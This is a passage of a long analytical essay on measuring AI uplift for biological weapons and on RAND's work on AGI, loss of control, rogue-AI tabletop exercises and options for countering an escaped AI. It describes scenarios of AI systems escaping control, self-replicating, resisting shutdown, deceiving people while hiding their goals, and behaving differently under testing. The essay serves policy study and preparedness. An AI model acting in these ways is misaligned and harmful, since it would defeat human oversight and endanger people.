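A model answers a question correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. If its ability rises by one unit, its chance of a correct answer rises to 73 per cent. On a question five units below its original ability, the same improvement raises its chance from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, which no ordinary test would detect. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another. On the harder tasks that still did, recent gains were concentrated in those thought to matter for real-world risk.

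A model's high score doesn't show how well a person will do with it. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices outscored the experts but scored only about half as high as the latest models did alone.

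### A trial in a real laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift in a laboratory. Most of them work at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

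The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, so they had less trouble with refusals than RAND's teams had in 2023. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

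| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | p = 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Grew cells, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| Estimated uplift on a typical task | | | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Estimated uplift on the core sequence | | | 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) |

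The first row is the main test that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and it shows no benefit. The last two rows come from a statistical model they chose after seeing how few people finished. It pools all five tasks and allows for differences between participants. If the model is right, each range has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, and both ranges include 1, the value for no effect. The cell result is suggestive, but the p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. Ordinary two-sided tests would give values roughly twice as large.

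Sceptics can therefore say that someone finally ran the right experiment and the chatbots didn't help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with models lost faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI adds, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, that basic virology is only a fraction of what a weapon requires. The trial did not include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the tasks into a single project.

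People who fear the models can cite the same trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so more of them might have finished with more time.

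The estimates look smaller in absolute terms. If 6.6 per cent of novices complete the core sequence unaided, an uplift of 1.32 would raise that to about 8.7 per cent, and the top of the range would raise it to about 15.5 per cent. It would be wrong to assume that 1.42 applies at every step in a sequence, because three such steps would multiply the chance of success by 2.9, more than twice Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together.

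How long the trial remains reassuring depends on why the models helped so little. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times' source that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a digest of new publications, reports that SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. If bad advice was the main problem, better models will remove it and the trial will soon stop being reassuring. It will stay reassuring for longer if participants mainly lacked hands-on skill. The votes for YouTube, where people can watch someone do the work, suggest that this skill mattered too.

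### Uplift becomes a company rule

AI companies had models to release and couldn't wait for this argument to be settled. In June 2025 OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said the company expected coming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's main concern was "novice uplift", the possibility that people with little scientific background could make lethal weapons with a model's help. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that possibility.

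Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but, "with some uncertainty", not CB-2. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records that the company also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

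The CB-1 judgment seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, in which models made no significant difference to novices, but the trial used models about a year older and applied a different burden of proof. Hong and colleagues report an effect only if they can show it, while a cautious company adds safeguards unless it can show that there is no effect. A range from 0.74 to 2.62 is too wide to show either. There is also no agreement on how much uplift counts as "meaningful", so two companies could reach opposite decisions from an estimate of 1.4.

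These decisions often rest on thin evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one with an earlier model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Amazon, which was not among the seven, also used human uplift studies, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). These trials test planning, as RAND's did.

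The problem is greater for CB-2, because it is hard to test experimentally whether a model can replace the world's best specialists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers note that Anthropic's judgment may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. They also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times its resources.

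Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold once covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That is hard to accept if The Next Web is also right that Anthropic thinks its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new definition, because those models would appear to meet the old one. The new wording may still be better, since a replacement for an expert is easier to recognize than significant help, but the change raised the threshold just as models were getting near it.

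### The baseline when everyone has AI

Uplift shrinks when the baseline improves. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to give their control group an internet without AI, and four of the group's 76 members still reported occasional use of AI tools. Few people outside a laboratory now have an internet without AI, which is the baseline these studies use.

Developers have begun to compare new models with other models instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, rates the model Beam's contribution to biological weapons as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models whose weights anyone can download. This may well be true of Beam. But suppose that each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent over the one before. Each developer can call its own contribution small, while together they multiply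 the chance by

1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The two baselines answer different questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model should ask what the release would change, and if an equally good model is already free to download, withholding another achieves little. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on screening DNA orders needs to know how dangerous attackers are now compared with a fixed date before they had AI. Both figures are worth publishing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attempts this by covering both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given everyone else's. The fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year because people who have never used AI are becoming scarce.

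### Many novices or one state programme

Some writers see the whole danger in the number of people who receive uplift, which a percentage of uplift doesn't measure. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the need for long training used to keep the number of capable people small, and that public AI systems now threaten to increase it. Dario Amodei, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, similarly argued that if enough malicious but otherwise average people get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Others focus on governments. enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis, mentions suspicious requests about pathogens that Anthropic's models received, apparently from state laboratories. In the same article, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy calls the net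 effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited.

To compare the two, an analyst has to multiply by the number of actors:

extra successes = number of actors × (chance with AI − chance without AI)

In an invented example, 1,000 willing novices each see their chance of making a weapon rise from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, while one state programme's chance rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The novices' chance grows fivefold, adding 0.4 expected successes, and the state's grows by half, adding 0.2. But a government that has a weapon may never use it. If it used the weapon one time in fifty, and the weapon killed a hundred times as many people as a novice's, the two groups would add equal expected harm. If any one of these guesses changed, one group would add more expected harm than the other.

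Nobody can make these guesses with confidence, and better uplift trials won't help, because they measure only the term in brackets. The sensible response is to report uplift separately for each kind of actor and make the weighting public so that officials can debate it. Anthropic's thresholds partly do this by separating people with basic training (CB-1) from teams that need rare experts (CB-2). RAND's operational capacity tiers do something similar for attackers who try to steal model weights.

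RAND's recent biosecurity work concentrates on safeguards that don't depend on settling the issue. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) picked out seven strategies to develop first. A RAND report of August 2026 set out nine, aimed at a range of possible attackers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo said nobody knows which actor will try first, but the window for building such defences "is open now".

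### When the system does the task itself

All these trials measure how well a person works with a model. That made sense for chatbots, but companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could begin to operate specialized biological software, so users might not need the expertise it normally requires. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), expects agents increasingly to coordinate such tools through whole projects, from planning to automated laboratory work.

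If an AI agent no longer needs a novice to operate it, a trial with novices could badly understate the danger, because it mostly measures the novices' skill at using chatbots. On the virology test, models scored half as high when novices used them to answer the questions as when the models answered directly. The higher score is the relevant one for an agent that works without a novice.

The definition of uplift still applies when a terrorist gives an agent a goal and it does all the work. His uplift is the agent's chance of success minus the chance he had alone. But the test has to change to measure the system working by itself. OpenAI already words its highest cyber threshold this way. *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. In September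 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that GPT-6 Astra had met this threshold. Biology is slower to reach this point because a person or machine still has to do the physical work.

This repair doesn't cover AI agents that take dangerous steps nobody asked for. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, but warns that agents with broad research goals and weak supervision might take such steps. Uplift can't measure that danger because there is no attacker for the AI to help.

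## 2025 to 2026: RAND on artificial general intelligence and loss of control

RAND began to study AI as an actor in world politics before it published the results of its first biology experiment. In December 2023 it launched an initiative on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, write that the initiative exists to determine how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They admit that its timing and consequences are uncertain but accept AGI as "a technically credible possibility". They argue that a government that assumed otherwise would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day AGI arrived.

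Defence planners often prepare for wars they think unlikely, because being unprepared would be disastrous. The same reasoning allowed RAND to work on AGI without first settling whether anyone would build it. Planners usually name an opponent for each contingency, and RAND treated an AI system as the opponent in one of its own.

### Five problems and the tools for each

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a paper on five "hard national security problems" that AGI might create. Mitre, a RAND vice president, presented them to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 25 March. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

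One problem Mitre describes is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. He also describes slower, systemic shifts. As armies adopt AGI, it may become easier to find forces than to hide them, or large numbers of weapons may start to beat precise ones. Even without an attack, a state that adopts the technology well could gain more than the state that invented it.

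Mitre's third problem, "empowered nonexperts", is the danger RAND had tested for in its biology study. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides a beginner through developing a weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he says AI agents may carry out some of the steps themselves.

Mitre calls the fourth problem "artificial entities". An AGI with advanced programming skills might break out of its developer's control, act across the internet and make decisions with far-reaching effects. It could be misaligned, and in the extreme case its goals could give it a reason to resist being switched off. This is almost the same argument that the AI safety community makes, and Mitre's source for it is the 2023 Senate testimony of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

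The last problem is instability. Governments and companies racing towards AGI might provoke the war that each hoped its lead would prevent. Mitre says a government's decision to act will depend on its rivals' intentions and on their perceived and actual capabilities. Singer made the same point about arms races in 1958.

Mitre gave the senators problems and very few remedies. Security officials usually start looking for a remedy by asking whether the actor is a state or a non-state group, and a simple rule shows why. A calculating attacker goes ahead if

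p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that the attack works, B is what the attacker gains from it, q is the chance that the victim identifies him and retaliates, and C is what the retaliation costs him. Deterrence raises q or C. Denial lowers p by keeping the attacker from the means, such as a stolen model or a dangerous material. Hardening lowers p by protecting the target, and it also limits the damage if the attack works. In a negotiation, the two sides look for terms that make attacking less attractive than leaving things as they are.

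Suppose an attack has an even chance of success and would gain the attacker 10 units of whatever he values, so the expected gain is 5. A state that expects an 80 per cent chance of losing 20 units to retaliation has an expected loss of 16, and holds back. A terrorist group with no territory, whose members are ready to die, might put the loss from retaliation at only 2 units. Its expected loss is then 1.6, so it attacks. If the government can't increase that loss, it has to push the chance of success below 16 per cent through denial or hardening.

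Applied to Mitre's five problems, this reasoning gives roughly the following:

| Problem | Actor | Tools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A rival state that gets one first | Deter it with forces that would survive a first strike; deny it stolen models; harden networks |
| Systemic shifts | Rival and allied states | Adopt the technology well; negotiate limits; there is no single attack to deter |
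| Empowered nonexperts | Terrorists, criminals and individuals | Deny them models and materials; harden networks and public health |
| Artificial entities | An AI system | Prevent its escape, contain it, harden what it might attack |
| Instability | Several governments and companies at once | Negotiate; keep channels open; harden forces so that nobody feels pressed to strike early |

RAND's later work on nonexperts fits the table. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other measures, monitoring of proliferation, early warning of disease outbreaks and more intelligence work. Governments already use all three against human groups.

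Deterrence is missing from the row for artificial entities. To deter an AI system, a government would have to know the system's goals, get a message to it and threaten something it values. Losing one copy may matter very little to a system that has thousands. The threat also has to be conditional, so that the system can avoid the punishment by holding back. A state that holds back keeps its territory and its army, but a government that finds an uncontrolled AI in the power grid will want to delete it whatever the AI does next. If the system expects deletion either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

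Threats might still work on a machine that valued its own survival and believed a promise of leniency. Officials can also deter the people who build such systems by punishing recklessness, though only before a system escapes. But officials have never bargained with a machine, while they have decades of experience with Moscow and Beijing.

### How fear of losing control changes the race

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. Secrecy, for example, may keep a wonder weapon from a rival, but a rival that can't see what is happening may fear the worst and act first.

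A RAND study applied game theory to the race between the United States and China. RAND told its newsletter readers that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. But both governments might instead decide that the risks of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first, which would make cooperation possible.

A made-up game, much simpler than the real race, shows what the outcome depends on. Each country either races or restrains itself. A country that races alone gains 10, and the one it leaves behind loses 10. If anybody races, there is a chance r of a loss of control that costs both countries 200. The payoffs to one country are then:

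| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 0 | −10 − 200r |
| Country races | 10 − 200r | −200r |

If r is 2 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 6 instead of 0 against a restrained rival, and −4 instead of −14 against a racing one. Both sides therefore race and get −4, although they could have had 0 if both had held back. If r is 10 per cent, racing against a restrained rival yields −10, so neither side wants to race first. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so each government needs to trust the other's restraint or be able to check it.

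In this game, whether the two governments can cooperate depends on the danger of loss of control, which has no human actor behind it. It also depends on what each government believes about r. If Washington puts r at 10 per cent and Beijing puts it at 2, Beijing will race and Washington will have to follow. Evidence about loss of control is therefore useful to diplomats as well as engineers, especially if both sides accept it.

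Some strategists would rather slow the race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which each power would threaten to attack the other's AI projects if they came too close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

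These are strong objections to MAIM as a military doctrine, and they draw on what RAND knows best: how governments interpret each other's threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes instead that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it. A country that can ride out a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about one. This would help with wonder weapons and instability, but much less with a loss of control, since the race might continue at full speed.

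In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to address both dangers. They argue that people need a way to live alongside AI that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough stability between rival powers to establish that arrangement. Because each depends on the other, on their account officials can't postpone dealing with loss of control until they have dealt with China.

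### Planning for a loss of control

Mitre also advised the government to plan for contingencies, and his first example was a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) examined what such planning would require. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already included loss of control among three scenarios for the US federal government. It borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats they can't predict exactly.

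Somani and colleagues define loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition mentions no attacker or hostile intent, so an official who applies it has to examine the state of the controls rather than ask who wants to do harm.

The definition leaves some hard cases open. If a system copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, a literal reader might say that control was not yet lost, because no consequences had followed. That would be a poor rule for an early-warning service. The word "adequately" also leaves room for argument. Four months later, another RAND paper defined loss of control more broadly, as AI systems operating outside human control in ways their developers or users did not intend, whatever the consequences. Somani and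 colleagues recommend that governments agree on a shared definition. In November 2025, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* said that policymakers still had no definition they could act on, although the term already appeared in a California bill and the EU's code of practice.

Somani and colleagues point to deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs, all of which researchers had already observed in some form in advanced models. Intelligence services also watch for warning signs, such as fuel convoys moving towards a border, but they know that one sign proves little, because armies also move fuel for exercises.

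The same problem affects tests of models. Imagine a test that flags 90 per cent of the models that could escape control, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that could not. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the chance that a flagged model is really dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

or 15 per cent. An official who declared an emergency at every flag would be wrong about 85 times in a hundred. If dangerous models often noticed the test and behaved well, so that it caught only 30 per cent of them, the figure would fall to 6 per cent. Somani and colleagues warn that models may act differently in tests than in use. They also note that most tests happen before release and that independent evaluators check few of the results.

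They divide the response to an incident into three stages:

| Stage | What is missing | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agreement on which capabilities and warning signs matter; outside checks on developers' tests; oversight of open-source models | Shared criteria; standard benchmarks; tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | A clear threshold for an emergency response; consistent rules among companies | Escalation protocols and drills; possibly mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
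| Containment | Methods that work against a capable AI system | Rapid and flexible containment measures; more research; better protection of weights and algorithms |

The escalation stage is the easiest for governments to put into practice, because ministries already have rules for who alerts the minister when a reactor leaks or a bank fails. Without such a rule, a laboratory that found a copy of its model running somewhere unexpected might spend days deciding whether to tell anyone, particularly if the news would hurt its share price.

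Delay makes an escaped AI system harder to contain because software can copy itself. If the system doubled its copies once a day, responders would have two copies to find after one day and 128 after a week. Real growth would depend on how many suitable computers the system could reach. Somani and colleagues similarly argue that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary measures such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly not enough.

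Their advice on containment is also the least specific. They recommend preparing rapid measures and doing more research, which is reasonable when nobody has a proven method but gives emergency managers little to rehearse. Gruetzemacher (2026), writing outside RAND, still found very little work on what to do after a system begins operating outside human control. He proposed a framework that combines containing and neutralizing the system with making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

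### What would an AI need in order to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined the safety community's most extreme claim, that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered.

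Forecasters have often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer doubted that such figures help policymakers, so his team took RAND's usual approach to threats and worked out how extinction might happen. The researchers examined whether and how an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human being, without assessing whether it would try.

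The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who might rebuild. The team found that disease could plausibly cause extinction, but that this would be hard to achieve. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cut 8.1 billion people to 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

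The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get them produced on a huge industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded from these scenarios that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept working after human society had collapsed.

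These four requirements form an attack chain with a machine as the attacker. They also match Singer's division of threat into capability and intent, since the objective is a matter of intent and the other three are capabilities. Officials can use the list without first settling whether AI will destroy the world. An inspector could look for AI systems with control over chemical plants, and an evaluator could test whether a model can deceive people over long periods.

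The analysis is weakest on intent. The team says that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but safety researchers have long argued that an AI might kill people as a side effect of some other goal. A system seeking as much computing power as possible could cover farmland with power plants and data centres, and starve people without intending to. Vermeer accepts that developers might unintentionally create a system with all four properties, so the chain of events could still begin with a human accident. But by requiring extinction to be an explicit objective, the analysis leaves out the safety community's best-known version of the danger.

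The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, raised another objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI that had permanently taken control would have no reason to hurry. The AI could order some people to kill others, or get a small group to make weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. Having that much time does weaken the argument that survivors in remote places would save the species. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is very hard, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

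The test is also narrow because Vermeer's team considered only human extinction, so a catastrophe that killed seven billion people would not count against its hypothesis. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis even harder to refute, since no scenario about future technology can be conclusive. Vermeer, a sceptic, concedes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, though he thinks doing so would be very difficult.

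Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, arguing that it makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. But someone could value the benefits highly and still favour a halt if the chance of extinction were large enough, and his team deliberately did not estimate that chance. His other recommendations don't depend on how likely extinction is. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance of pandemics would reduce the danger whether a person or a machine caused it.

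### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In the spring of 2025, RAND asked officials and analysts to role-play the response to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet members discuss crises and advise the president. The format comes from RAND's older "Day After" exercises.

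The four runs had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one that had only officials as players. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and technology would otherwise be much the same.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they have no known motive.

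Before they learned this, the players in every run tried to work out who had attacked. Their preferred responses depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Part for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
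| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks together, quickly | Essential partner |

A government can't easily mobilize against China and share its network defences with China at the same time. The players therefore wanted much faster ways to attribute an attack, including ways to find out who had built or owned the AI agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

An invented calculation shows how much may depend on this. Suppose that confronting China over an attack by a rogue AI would cost 100 units, while cooperating with China after a real Chinese attack would cost 40. If p is the chance that China did it, confrontation is the better choice only if

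p × 40 > (1 − p) × 100

which means that p must exceed about 71 per cent. With the two costs reversed, 29 per cent would be enough. Two advisers could agree completely about the evidence and still recommend opposite policies.

The players also looked for steps they would not regret, whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The players didn't know whether the government could carry out a shutdown or which systems it should unplug first. They moved towards more aggressive measures because they were uncertain about further attacks.

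In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Players in all four runs asked for backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to Beijing, both prepared in advance. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organize a response.

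Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

The players' crisis management habits were useful even against an AI. They knew how to divide responsibilities, ask for intelligence, call allies and worry about public order. Attribution was also useful, but for a different purpose than identifying a hostile state to threaten. Once officials know that the attacker is a rogue AI, they know they should stop preparing to threaten anyone, and identifying its developer mainly helps them find technical help.

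RAND's scenario gave the AI no motive and did not have it communicate, so the exercise couldn't show whether bargaining with such a system would work. The players asked for a better understanding of the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. They also discussed deterrence, but against China and other states that might take advantage of the crisis.

Players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what governments would do, and no evidence of how likely the crisis is. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of a loss of control, and RAND analysts picked out the lessons from session notes. Investigators in a real crisis might also fail to reach a firm answer within a week, or at all. The exercise was better at exposing missing plans, since experienced officials found that they didn't know whom to call or what they could switch off.

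RAND also disclosed more about its funding than it had in its report on model weights. Smith and colleagues name the donors behind the research, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety work.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 in each. Officials found that they lacked a threshold for an emergency, even though the scenario had no rogue AI. In it, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model with open weights and few restrictions, so the government could no longer control the danger by putting pressure on one company.

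The European players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. They wanted agreed thresholds and independent experts, which Somani and colleagues had also recommended for a loss of control. These preparations are therefore useful against human criminals too, which makes them easier to justify to an official who doubts that an AI will ever escape.

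### Stopping a rogue AI after it has spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, addressed the question the players could not answer. He assumed the worst case, an AI spreading around the world and posing an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered three measures that the United States might in theory take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

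| Measure | Vermeer's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Very uncertain effect, enormous damage to infrastructure and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | Formidable practical obstacles, severe disruption and probably incomplete results |
| Releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue AI | Speculative, and the hunter might itself escape control |

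Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore paramount. The last point returns RAND to the safety community's traditional position. Alignment researchers had long said that humanity might not get a second chance with a powerful misaligned system. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, identified three possible second chances and judged all of them poor.

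His choice of options makes the result bleaker. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks, because they don't have global reach, though they could matter a great deal if responders caught the system early. He also sets aside deterring, coercing or persuading a rogue AI, although he says such methods are probably critical to an overall strategy. These RAND exercises and papers don't explain how anyone would negotiate with a rogue AI, even though one paper considers whether to set off nuclear weapons against one.

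Hardening a system does not require knowing an attacker's motive. A water plant with manual controls can keep running whether a Chinese hacker, a criminal or an AI has broken into its computers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy. Resilience may become more important as robots spread. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings.

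It is uncertain how far hardening can protect against a system much cleverer than its defenders. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence. The post points out that if such protection worked, it would also stop a rogue state or company that tried to seize power with an obedient superintelligence, and even freely available models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. These benefits are so large that even modest progress would be worthwhile, but their size is also a reason to doubt that the protection is as feasible as RAND suggests. Hardening a power grid also offers less protection if its operators have already put the dangerous system in charge of it.

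## 2025 to 2026: treating the AI system itself as the threat actor

RAND's 2024 scale of attackers had no tier for a model that steals its own weights, and its later work on loss of control mostly dealt with how governments would cope once a system had escaped. Other organizations took the simpler approach of putting the model in categories that security officials already use for people. The insider was the obvious choice, because an AI model working in a government agency has accounts, permissions and access to files.

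### The model as an insider

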